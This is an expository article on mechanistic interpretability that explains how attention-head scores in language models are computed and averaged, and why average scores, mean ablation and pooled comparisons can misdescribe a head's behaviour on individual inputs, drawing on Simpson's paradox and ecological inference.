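# When average attention-head scores misdescribe what a language model does on a given input

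## Attention heads, the scores given to them and how the scores are averaged

Large language models predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Almost all of them are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers, each with a set of attention heads. An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still experiment on, has about 120 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 heads in all.

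Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which computations a trained network carries out. Researchers commonly describe an attention head by a single score, averaged over many prompts and token positions, and then give the head a name that fits the score, such as "induction head" or "retrieval head". It is then easy to talk as if the score described what the head does on each input. Whether it does depends on what the score measures and at which step the averaging is done.

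### What a head computes

At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts out as a representation of the token itself, and each layer adds something to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic. Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$ as it reaches the head. The head multiplies the vector at the current position $i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the vectors at all positions up to $i$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get keys. The dot product of query and key measures how well two positions match, and the softmax function turns the matches into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one:

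$$a_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $d_h$ is the dimension of the head. The head also computes a value, $x_j W_V$, at each position. It mixes the values in proportion to the weights, and a last matrix $W_O$ carries the mixture back to the size of the residual stream:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

The layer then adds $h_i$ and the outputs of the other heads to the residual stream at position $i$. Researchers say that a head "attends to" the token at position $j$ when $a_{i,j}$ is large.

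Training fixes the four matrices, but the weights $a_{i,j}$ vary with the prompt and the position within it. A head therefore has no fixed attention pattern, and a single number for it has to summarize many values.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, to get one raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so the logits are a sum that includes one term per head, ignoring a normalisation step. Researchers usually measure behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one.

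### Three families of head score

A head score is any number that researchers assign to a head based on its attention pattern, its output or the effect of intervening on it. The per-input score is the head score on one prompt (and, where stated, at one token position) before any averaging.

**Attention-pattern scores** use only the weights $a_{i,j}$. Suppose a text contains some token A followed by B, and later A again. An induction head attends from the second A back to B, which helps the model predict B a second time. To find such heads, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave GPT-2 small sequences of 100 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The induction score is the average attention from each token in the repeat to the token that came after its first occurrence, 99 places back:

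$$\text{induction}(h) = \operatorname{mean}_i\; a_{i,\,i-99}$$

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a tool from the AI company Anthropic for inspecting heads, computes the same kind of average on ordinary text.

The retrieval score comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They hid a short sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answers. A head gets credit for a token if, while the model generates that token, the head's most attended position lies inside the needle and holds the same token. With $k$ for the needle's tokens and $g_h$ for the tokens that head $h$ copied in this sense,

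$$\text{retrieval}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. The rule counts only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that it can miss heads that retrieve by meaning, for instance when the answer paraphrases the source. The alternative score in that work adds up all the attention from the question to the relevant document.

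Attention weights show where a head takes its information from, but there is a good deal of evidence that they are a poor guide to whether that information matters. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review of the field, describes experiments from 2019 in which very different attention patterns produced identical predictions, and others in which the heads with the highest average attention were not the ones whose removal hurt performance most.

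**Output scores** ask what the head writes. Wang and colleagues take the dot product of the head's output on prompt $x$ with the unembedding vector of a candidate answer:

$$\text{output}(h, x) = \langle h(x),\, W_U[\text{answer}] \rangle$$

Subtracting the same quantity for the wrong answer gives the head's direct effect on the logit difference. Its scale is only approximate, because GPT-2 normalises the residual stream before the unembedding. It also leaves out the head's effects through later heads.

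**Causal scores** come from changing the head and watching the model. Let $M$ be the logit difference (or another measure of behaviour), $a$ the head's normal output and $a'$ a replacement. The score is

$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a)$$

Researchers call the replacement an ablation, and the variants differ in the choice of $a'$. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation uses the head's output on a different prompt. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the head's average output as a constant. Mean ablation keeps that constant and removes only what varies from prompt to prompt, but it also makes the score for a single input depend on an average over the reference set. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes mean ablation, which inserts the average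 activation, from resample ablation repeated over many samples, which averages the effects of different activations. The two can give different results in a non-linear network.

Activation patching is resample ablation with a carefully chosen second prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt, replacing one head's activation with the saved one, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each head shows which heads carry the identity of the landmark. Heads that carry only the fact that the sentence is in English, or that it concerns a location, are not detected, because the two prompts share those features. Heimersheim and Nanda stress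 that a patching result is evidence only about behaviour on the distribution of prompts used to obtain it.

Patching needs a separate run for every head, which gets expensive. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with one gradient calculation:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot (a' - a)$$

This is a straight-line approximation, so the score for a single input can be wrong even before any averaging. *AtP* (2024) describes one failure, which occurs when the softmax is saturated, meaning that nearly all the attention is already on one token. The gradient is then close to zero even if a large change to the query or key would redirect the head. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters and traced most of the error to non-linearities in the layers after the head. They derive a correction from second derivatives and consider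 the estimate unreliable when the correction is about as large as the estimate itself.

### From per-input scores to a named head

The usual pipeline has six steps.

1. Score the head on each prompt, at each token position.
2. Sum over positions, which leaves one number per prompt.
3. Average over prompts, which leaves one number per head.
4. Rank the heads.
5. Keep those above a threshold.
6. Look at what the survivors attend to and write, and name them.

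Averaging happens at steps 2 and 3. With $s(h,x,t)$ for the score of head $h$ on prompt $x$ at position $t$, and $D$ for the set of prompts,

$$S(h) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \sum_{t} s(h, x, t)$$

Step 2 sums the scores across positions rather than averaging them, but it discards the same information, because positive and negative scores at different positions offset each other either way. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out that automatic methods commonly sum over positions without comment, while researchers who trace a computation by hand tend to keep positions separate.

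To find retrieval heads, for example, Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests per model, combining three sets of needle, question and background text with 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens and 10 needle depths. For each test, they pooled the needle's tokens into one score per head, then averaged each head's scores over all tests. They call a head a retrieval head if its average exceeds 0.1, which is true of about 3% to 6% of heads.

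The cut-off for selecting heads is a convention. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) treats it as an adjustable setting, and *DySCO* (2026), which uses the query-focused score, says the usual practice is to take the top 1% to 2% of heads. Wang and colleagues say they chose the 2% effect size for one of their groups of heads arbitrarily.

### Circuits and the indirect object task

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to its discoverers, carries out a task. Researchers often build one by keeping whatever passes the threshold in step 5. They then grade it by faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when they replace everything outside the circuit. In the version from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods,

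$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ the full model, $C$ the circuit and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's logit difference.

The most heavily studied circuit belongs to the indirect object identification task, which Wang and colleagues introduced. Each prompt mentions two people, repeats one of them, and stops where the other name should come. The two names can appear in either order at the start:

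- ABBA: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- BABA: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"

A is the indirect object, Mary, and B is the subject, John. The right answer is Mary both times. Across 100,000 prompts from 15 templates (each in both name orders), GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56.

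Wang and colleagues explained this behaviour with 26 heads in seven groups. The numbers in the table give layer and head, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role in the 2022 account |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the repetition by another route, using the previous-token heads |
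| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Push down the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are knocked out |

Ablating all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads unexpectedly compensated. A low ablation score is therefore weak evidence that a head was inactive in the intact model.

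This account dates from 2022, and later experiments with other prompts have complicated it. It also covers only GPT-2 small, which Mueller and colleagues caution may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms than larger models do.

When run on its own, the circuit had an average logit difference 0.46 below the full model's. It therefore recovered 87% of the full model's average logit difference, a figure Wang and colleagues calculated by dividing one average by the other, without subtracting a fully ablated baseline. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, instead computed the percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages. They got substantially higher averages, and the percentages varied widely from prompt to prompt.

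To compare two circuits, researchers often use the Jaccard index, the number of items two sets share divided by the number in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two circuits of 20 heads with 10 in common score 10/30, or about 0.33. The index depends only on which heads are in each circuit, so a head whose score falls from just above the threshold to just below it counts as a full disagreement, however small the change.

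### Three claims of rising strength

"Head $h$ is a retrieval head" can mean several things, and the evidence each one needs is different.

The weakest claim is that the head matters on average, meaning that $S(h)$ is large over some set of prompts. The pipeline measures this, so there is little reason to dispute the claim if the per-input scores are sound.

The stronger claim that the head matters on a typical input requires the per-input scores, or at least their median and spread. Wu and colleagues' threshold of 0.1 falls far short of establishing this, since a head can pass while copying one needle token in ten. In their data, 12 heads of a long-context version of Llama-2-7B were active in every context they tried, while weaker heads, also called retrieval heads, responded only to certain tokens and contexts. Similarly, earlier work had labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, another small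 open model, as a previous-token head. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked it on 150 passages of general text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

The strongest claim is that the head does the same job on every input. Even a complete list of per-input scores can't establish this, because a score can be high on two prompts for unrelated reasons. Establishing it requires knowing the mechanism, which includes the signals the head reads, how it combines them and what it writes. Luger and colleagues examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial Anthropic model, that earlier work had identified as helping to measure the width of a line of text. The head attends from one line break to the previous one, but it also attends from the later pieces of a long word to the earlier ones, and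 from the last three digits of a year to the leading 1. This last behaviour doesn't occur for all such years. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones.

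## What an average score leaves undetermined

How much an average score reveals about a typical input, let alone about every input, depends on how the per-input scores spread around it.

Let $s(h,x)$ be the amount by which head $h$ raises the logit difference on prompt $x$, summed over token positions. In an ablation experiment this is $-\Delta$, so a positive number means that the head helps the model towards the right answer. If the prompts come from a distribution $D$, the population score is the expected value of the per-input score:

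$$\mu(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,s(h,x)\,]$$

In the usual pipeline, $S(h)$ estimates $\mu(h)$ from a finite sample. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but very different sets of per-input scores can still have the same mean.

### Three heads with a mean of 0.5

| Head | Per-input scores | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Prompts it doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.5 on every prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
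| Rare | 5.0 on 10% of prompts, zero elsewhere | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 90% |
| Two-way | +1.5 on 60% of prompts, −1.0 on 40% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.22 | 40% |

These invented heads would tie in any ranking by average score, but removing them has different effects. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3.56, GPT-2 small's mean on the indirect object task, on every prompt. Removing the steady head lowers it to 3.06, and every answer stays right. Removing the rare head makes one answer in ten wrong, because subtracting 5.0 from the logit difference on those prompts makes it negative. Removing the two-way head changes no answers, but the logit difference shrinks on 60% of prompts and grows on the other 40%.

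The rare head illustrates dilution, in which a large effect on a few inputs produces a small average score. If the effect of 5.0 occurred on 1% of prompts, the average would be 0.05 and the head would probably fall below the cutoff. The effect might not appear in the data at all, since a sample of 50 prompts has a 60% chance of containing none of the prompts where it occurs.

The two-way head's positive and negative scores partly cancel in the average, as scores can also do across token positions. If the same two effects occurred on 40% and 60% of prompts, the average would be exactly zero, even though the head would change the output on every prompt.

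Attention weights are never negative, so averaging attention-pattern scores can dilute them but can't make them cancel. Output and causal scores can cancel, and a simple check for this is to average their absolute values. The result is 0.5 for both the steady and rare heads and 1.3 for the two-way head. This check doesn't separate the steady head from the rare one, and measurement noise alone can produce a positive score.

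Some published figures are ratios of totals rather than averages of per-input scores. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* that such ratios, which include precision, generally differ from the mean of the per-example ratios. The two agree if every example has the same denominator or the same ratio. Circuit faithfulness has this problem. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 8 on one prompt and 1 on another, and a circuit reaches 6 and 1. Dividing the totals gives 78%, while averaging the two percentages gives 87.5%. Yuan and colleagues also prove that the Dice coefficient, a common overlap measure, becomes almost identical to plain accuracy when averaged example by example.

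### What the mean and the spread do guarantee

If no per-input score exceeds some maximum $m$, the mean sets a floor under the share of inputs that the head helps. Call that share $p$. The inputs it helps contribute at most $m$ each, and the rest contribute zero or less, so

$$\mu \le p\,m \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \ge \frac{\mu}{m}$$

If a head's mean score is 0.5 and its maximum is 5, it must help on at least 10% of inputs. A head that scores 5 on 10% of inputs and 0 on the rest meets this minimum exactly, so the mean and maximum alone can't establish a higher one. Without a maximum, a positive mean guarantees only that the head helps on at least one input.

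The retrieval score runs from 0 to 1, so the same argument applies to Wu and colleagues' threshold of 0.1. A head with an average above 0.1 must have copied at least one needle token in more than a tenth of the tests. Averages near the top of a bounded scale are much more informative. A head with an average of 0.95 must score at least 0.5 on at least 90% of tests, because every score below 0.5 falls more than 0.5 short of the maximum, and the average shortfall is only 0.05.

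The standard deviation $\sigma$ adds a good deal. Cantelli's inequality limits how much of a distribution can lie far below its mean, and the case needed here has a short proof. Negative scores only pull the mean down, so replacing them with zeros can't lower it. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how large the result can be:

$$\mu \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[s \cdot \mathbf{1}_{s>0}\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[s^2]\; p}$$

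Here $\mathbf{1}_{s>0}$ equals 1 when the score is positive and 0 otherwise. Since $\mathbb{E}[s^2] = \mu^2 + \sigma^2$, squaring both sides gives $p \ge \mu^2/(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$ for any head with a positive mean. Writing $c = \sigma/\mu$ for the spread relative to the mean,

$$P(s \le 0) \;\le\; \frac{c^2}{1+c^2}$$

| $c$ | Largest possible share with zero or opposite effect | Share if the scores follow a bell curve |
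|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 16% |
| 2 | 80% | 31% |
| 3 | 90% | 37% |

The middle column is a worst case, and the right-hand column shows how far below it real data may fall. The rare head, with $c = 3$, reaches the worst case, with exactly 90% of prompts at or below zero. The two-way head, with $c$ of about 2.4, has 40% of prompts at or below zero, compared with a limit of 86%.

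If the standard deviation is smaller than the mean, the head helps on more than half of inputs, so the claim about a typical input at least has the right sign. To guarantee that the head helps on 95% of inputs, the ratio of standard deviation to mean, $c$, must be below about 0.23. The value of $c$ for real heads has to be measured, and measurement noise inflates it, which makes the bound conservative.

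A standard error can't replace the standard deviation here. With 600 prompts and $c = 1$, the standard error is about 4% of the mean, which looks precise on a chart, but the bound still allows half of all inputs to get no help from the head.

### Simpson reversals

Comparing two averages brings a further problem. A Simpson reversal is a comparison or trend that holds within every group and flips when the groups are pooled. The usual illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) also discusses, is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. These are the 1973 figures for the six largest departments:

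| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Overall, men were admitted at a far higher rate. But half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, while only 7% of the women did. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, recalculated the overall admission rates using the same department weights for both sexes and got 39% for men and 43% for women. Men had a slight edge in departments C and E, so the comparison does not reverse in every department, but the cause is the same as in a full reversal.

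*Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner example, an online service that runs in two data centres. From one minute to the next, the success rate rises from 80% (40 of 50 requests) to 90% (45 of 50) in the first centre, and from 50% (10 of 20) to 55% (55 of 100) in the second. But the overall success rate falls from 71% to 67%, because the second centre, which has the lower success rate, now handles most of the requests.

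Both examples need a change of weights. The general result, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, is that no reversal can occur if the grouping is uncorrelated with whatever is under comparison. For two heads $h$ and $k$ averaged over the same prompts, this takes one line. Let $w_g$ be the share of prompts of type $g$ and $\mu_g$ the average score within that type:

$$\mu(h) - \mu(k) = \sum_g w_g\,\big[\mu_g(h) - \mu_g(k)\big]$$

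If $h$ scores higher than $k$ on every prompt type, each bracket is positive and so is the sum. A Simpson reversal therefore can't occur when both heads are averaged over the same prompts, as in an ordinary ranking of heads within one experiment. It can occur when each head's average includes only the inputs on which that head is active, because the two heads then have different mixes of prompt types.

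When neither of two heads scores higher on every type of prompt, their ranking by average score can depend on the mix of prompts. Suppose one head scores 1.0 on questions and 0.2 on statements, and another scores 0.4 on both. The first head's average is 0.6 if half the prompts are questions, which is higher than the second's, but only 0.36 if a fifth are, which is lower. We therefore can't say which head is most important without specifying the prompts.

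Reversals become possible when researchers compare one head across two datasets, or across two checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) with different prompts:

| | Effect on type 1 | Effect on type 2 | Mix of types 1 and 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.2 | 1.0 | 20/80 | 0.84 |
| Later checkpoint | 0.3 | 1.1 | 80/20 | 0.46 |

The head's effect grew by 0.1 on both types of prompt, but its average effect fell by 0.38, almost half, because the mix of prompts changed. The stronger effects added 0.10 to the average, and the changed mix subtracted 0.48. With equal shares of the two types at both checkpoints, the average would have risen from 0.6 to 0.7.

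Testing both checkpoints on one fixed set of prompts prevents this. But the set can change unintentionally, for instance if the researchers keep only the prompts that each checkpoint answers correctly.

An overall average is sometimes a better guide than the averages within groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of American college admission tests between 1992 and 2002. The average verbal score fell in every band of school grades, including from 619 to 607 among A+ students, while the overall average rose from 501 to 516. A likely reason is grade inflation, which moved the best students in each band into the next one up and lowered the average of both. The overall average is the better guide in this case. Grouping prompts by something that changes during training, such as the model's confidence, can mislead in the same way.

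Trends can reverse too, and they can do so for a single head on a single set of prompts. Suppose a researcher plots a head's effect against its attention to the key token:

| | Attention | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt type 1 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 |
| Prompt type 2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 |

Within each prompt type, the slope of effect against attention is +5, so more attention goes with a larger effect. A line through all six points has a slope of about −2.8, because about 93% of the variation in attention lies between the two types and the type with less attention has the larger effects. The pooled line alone would suggest that attending to the token reduces the effect. For the same reason, a weak pooled correlation between attention and effect doesn't show that attention is uninformative within a prompt type.

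Reversals are probably uncommon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which they occurred in no more than about 3% of randomly generated tables, but it cautions that researchers can group real data in many ways. For head scores, the most important question is whether both sides of a comparison used the same mix of prompts, which is easy to check.

### The average inside mean ablation

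Averaging can affect even a head's score on a single input, because mean ablation replaces the head's output with an average. Kadem and Zheng write that mean ablation is usually preferred to zero ablation because it is less likely to give later layers an activation that never occurs in normal operation, but they consider it only a partial solution. If a head has two output states, for instance, the mean can fall between them and match neither.

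Suppose a head writes a signal of +1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the other half, and a later layer responds only to the signal's size, adding 1 to the logit difference in both cases. Mean ablation replaces the signal with its average, 0, which the head never produces. This lowers the logit difference by 1 on every prompt, so the head looks important. Resample ablation inserts +1 or −1 and changes nothing, so the head looks idle. The model depends on a signal of size 1 from this head but doesn't use the sign.

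Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of ablating a component. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the damage done by passing misleading information to later layers, either because the replacement value resembles the component's output on a different input or because it is inconsistent with the outputs of other components. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement that harms the model's performance least on average. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do better, since a random replacement is a mixture of constants, each at least as harmful on average as the best one. In the two-state example, the best constant is +1 (or −1) and does no harm, so the whole effect of mean ablation was spoofing.

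Li and Janson replaced the outputs of heads and feed-forward layers in GPT-2 small with the best constant for the indirect object task. For the median component, this did 33% as much harm as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. This suggests that about two thirds of a typical mean-ablation score on this task comes from the replacement rather than from the missing information. The ranking of components is more reliable than the size of their scores. Li and Janson compared each method with patching from a prompt that differs only in the names, and the rank correlation was 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, 0.59 for zero ablation and 0.91 for the best constant. However, the best constant is chosen for a whole set of prompts, so it can be a poor replacement on some of them.

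Zero and mean ablation can give contradictory results about whether a head has any effect. In a small experiment on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, an independent researcher looked for the head responsible for a "feature", a direction in the residual stream that was active when a phrase repeated. Zeroing one head in layer 12 cut the feature's activity by 57%, but replacing the head's output with its mean raised the activity by 7%. The feature may have depended on the constant part of the output, which mean ablation leaves in place, and hardly at all on the part that varies. Or later computations may behave erratically when a head outputs exactly zero, which doesn't happen in normal use. The experiment covered a single layer of a single model, so it shows that such contradictions occur but provides little evidence of how often.

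Mean ablation also has a practical weakness. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, found that mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another in preliminary tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. The study therefore relied on zero ablation, and treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the head in the sense that removing it completely does harm.

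In other experiments the choice made little difference. *Successor Heads* (2023), which studied heads that map an item in a sequence to the next one, such as Monday to Tuesday, found that switching from mean to resample ablation hardly changed its results. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) plotted the individual coordinates of the mixed values that heads pass to $W_O$. In RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, most coordinates had a single peak at about zero, so the mean is a reasonable replacement for them. A minority did not, and one had two peaks, neither of them at zero. They proposed replacing each coordinate with its most common value instead. When they did this to a random half of the coordinates in Mistral 7B, next-word accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3%, compared with 49.7% for the mean and 48.0% for zero.

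Checking coordinates one at a time can miss the problem, however, as neuroscientists found with simulated neurons. In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) started from measurements of crab neurons, whose potassium conductances varied three- to fourfold between animals even though this type of neuron has a characteristic firing pattern. (A conductance measures how readily a given kind of ion crosses the cell membrane.) They built 2,000 model neurons, each with random values for five conductances, and 164 of them fired bursts of exactly one spike. The researchers then averaged the conductances of those 164, as modellers commonly do with laboratory data, and the neuron they built from the averages fired three spikes per burst.

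The average misrepresents the one-spike neurons because a second spike requires both a high sodium conductance and a high conductance for one type of potassium current. One-spike neurons can therefore have a high value for either conductance but not both, so they fill an L-shaped region when one is plotted against the other. One of them had a sodium value of 400 and a potassium value of 20, and another had 50 and 100. A neuron with 229 and 60, close to halfway between them, fired two spikes, though its other conductances also differed. The average of the one-spike neurons falls between the arms of the L, where there are almost no one-spike neurons. Of 500 further models drawn from within one standard deviation of that average, only 28% fired single spikes.

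The histogram of each conductance showed no sign of two classes, and the gap appeared only when the conductances were plotted together. So Pochinkov and colleagues' finding that most coordinates are single-peaked is less reassuring than it seems, because a head's output has dozens of coordinates and its mean could fall in a similar gap. But averaging doesn't always fail, and Golowasch and colleagues found that the averaged model had the right number of spikes for neurons with two or more spikes per burst.

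A circuit built from average scores can be wrong in the same way. If a model uses heads P and Q on half of its prompts and R and T on the other half, all four may pass the threshold, but the resulting four-head circuit doesn't match what the model does on any prompt. Examining a single prompt closely can also mislead. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, a later review, describes how early researchers on neural circuits took one clear example of a connection between two neurons and assumed it held in general.

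### Different effects and different mechanisms

Per-input scores that differ in size or sign are a case of effect heterogeneity. Mechanism heterogeneity means that the model handles different inputs with different computations, whether or not the scores differ. Either can occur without the other, as these invented examples show:

| | One mechanism | Different mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar scores** | The head copies the name it attends to. It always attends to the right name and adds 0.5. | The head adds 0.5 on some prompts by copying the right name, and 0.5 on others by suppressing the wrong one. |
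| **Different scores** | The head copies the name it attends to. It attends to the right name on 60% of prompts (+1.5) and to the wrong one on 40% (−1.0). | The head copies the right name on 60% of prompts (+1.5). On the other 40% it signals that a word has repeated, which happens to favour the wrong name (−1.0). |

Both cells in the bottom row describe the two-way head from earlier, with the same mean, spread and per-input scores. One rule applied to different inputs can produce even a change of sign, which looks like the clearest evidence that a head does two different jobs. In the top right cell, the score is the same on every input even though the head uses two mechanisms.

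A researcher could distinguish the two versions of the two-way head by checking whether the sign of the score follows the name the head attends to, and then forcing the attention onto the other name. If the head only copies, the sign should flip. If it signals repetition on some prompts, redirecting its attention on those prompts should have a different effect.

Unlike a drug's effect on one patient, a head's effect on one input can be measured. In the drug trial that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, 20 of 40 treated patients recovered, and so did 6 of 12 untreated ones. The drug may have done nothing, or it may have cured some patients and harmed as many others. The totals don't show which, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. But a researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, once with the head intact and once with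 it ablated, and subtract one result from the other.

In resample ablation, a head's measured effect on a prompt depends on which other prompt supplied the replacement activation, so a fair per-input score needs several replacements. Storing one score for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on 10,000 prompts takes only about six megabytes. When a paper reports only averages and the individual scores aren't available, readers have to infer the effects on each type of prompt from those averages.

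## Recovering effects by prompt type from published averages

A laboratory that has kept its per-input scores can average them by prompt type, and anyone with the model and the prompts can rerun the experiment. An outside reader without those scores can't rerun the experiment if the company keeps its model closed or the researchers never released their prompts. That reader has only one average per dataset and perhaps the share of each prompt type in it.

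Statisticians call this problem ecological inference, which means estimating facts about individuals or subgroups from group averages alone. Social scientists have worked on it for more than seventy years, because census offices publish totals by area and ballots are secret. Applying their methods to attention heads is an extrapolation, not an established practice. The head scores in the examples are invented unless they come with a source.

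*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) gives the classic warning, using 1930 US census data on foreign birth and illiteracy. Among people aged ten and over, 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of the native-born, a correlation of +0.118 across individuals. But across the 48 states, the correlation between the percentage born abroad and the percentage illiterate was −0.526. A reader with only the state figures would have concluded that immigrants were more literate than natives. The usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born were well schooled.

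Robinson traced the problem to what the state percentages contain. They depend only on how many residents were foreign-born and how many were illiterate, and many different overlaps between those two groups fit the same totals. The individual correlation $r$ combines the correlation across areas, $r_e$, with the average correlation within areas, $r_w$. Rearranged, Robinson's equation is

$$r = \eta_X \eta_Y\, r_e + \sqrt{1-\eta_X^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_Y^2}\; r_w$$

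where $\eta_X$ and $\eta_Y$ run from 0 to 1 and measure how much the areas differ in each variable. Most of the variation in literacy and birthplace is between people in the same state, so $r_e$ gets a small weight, and $r_w$, which the published percentages don't contain, gets a large one.

Correlations across areas also tend to grow as the areas get larger. Robinson found a correlation between race and illiteracy of 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across nine census divisions. A strong correlation across a few large datasets may therefore result partly from grouping the prompts coarsely.

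### Limits that need no assumptions

Suppose that each prompt in dataset $d$ is of type A or type B. Let $p_d$ be the share of type A, $A_d$ and $B_d$ the head's average scores on the two types, and $S_d$ the published average. Then

$$S_d = p_d A_d + (1-p_d)\,B_d$$

Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, call this the accounting identity. It holds exactly, but each dataset adds two unknowns and only one equation.

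In 1953 the sociologists Duncan and Davis showed that if an outcome has a minimum and a maximum, the identity still rules out some values. The retrieval score runs from 0 to 1. For a given published average, the type-A average is highest if the head scores 0 on type B and lowest if it scores 1 there, so

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{S_d-(1-p_d)}{p_d}\right) \;\le\; A_d \;\le\; \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{S_d}{p_d}\right)$$

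| Share of type A | Published average | Possible type-A average | Possible type-B average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2 | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 80% | 0.95 | 0.94 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 |

In the first row, the overall average limits the possible averages for the majority type but not for the minority. In the second row, either type could have any average, although the two must add up to 1. An overall average near the top of the scale, as in the third row, limits both. In *Monotone Ecological Inference*, Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) give a version of these bounds for any outcome with known limits and show that the bounds can't be narrowed without further information.

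Haklay and colleagues found a 42% rate for the supposed previous-token head in Pythia-160M. If 80% of their passages had been prose and the rest code, the bounds on the rate for prose would be 27.5% and 52.5%. The label would then be doubtful for prose regardless of the rate for code, which could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

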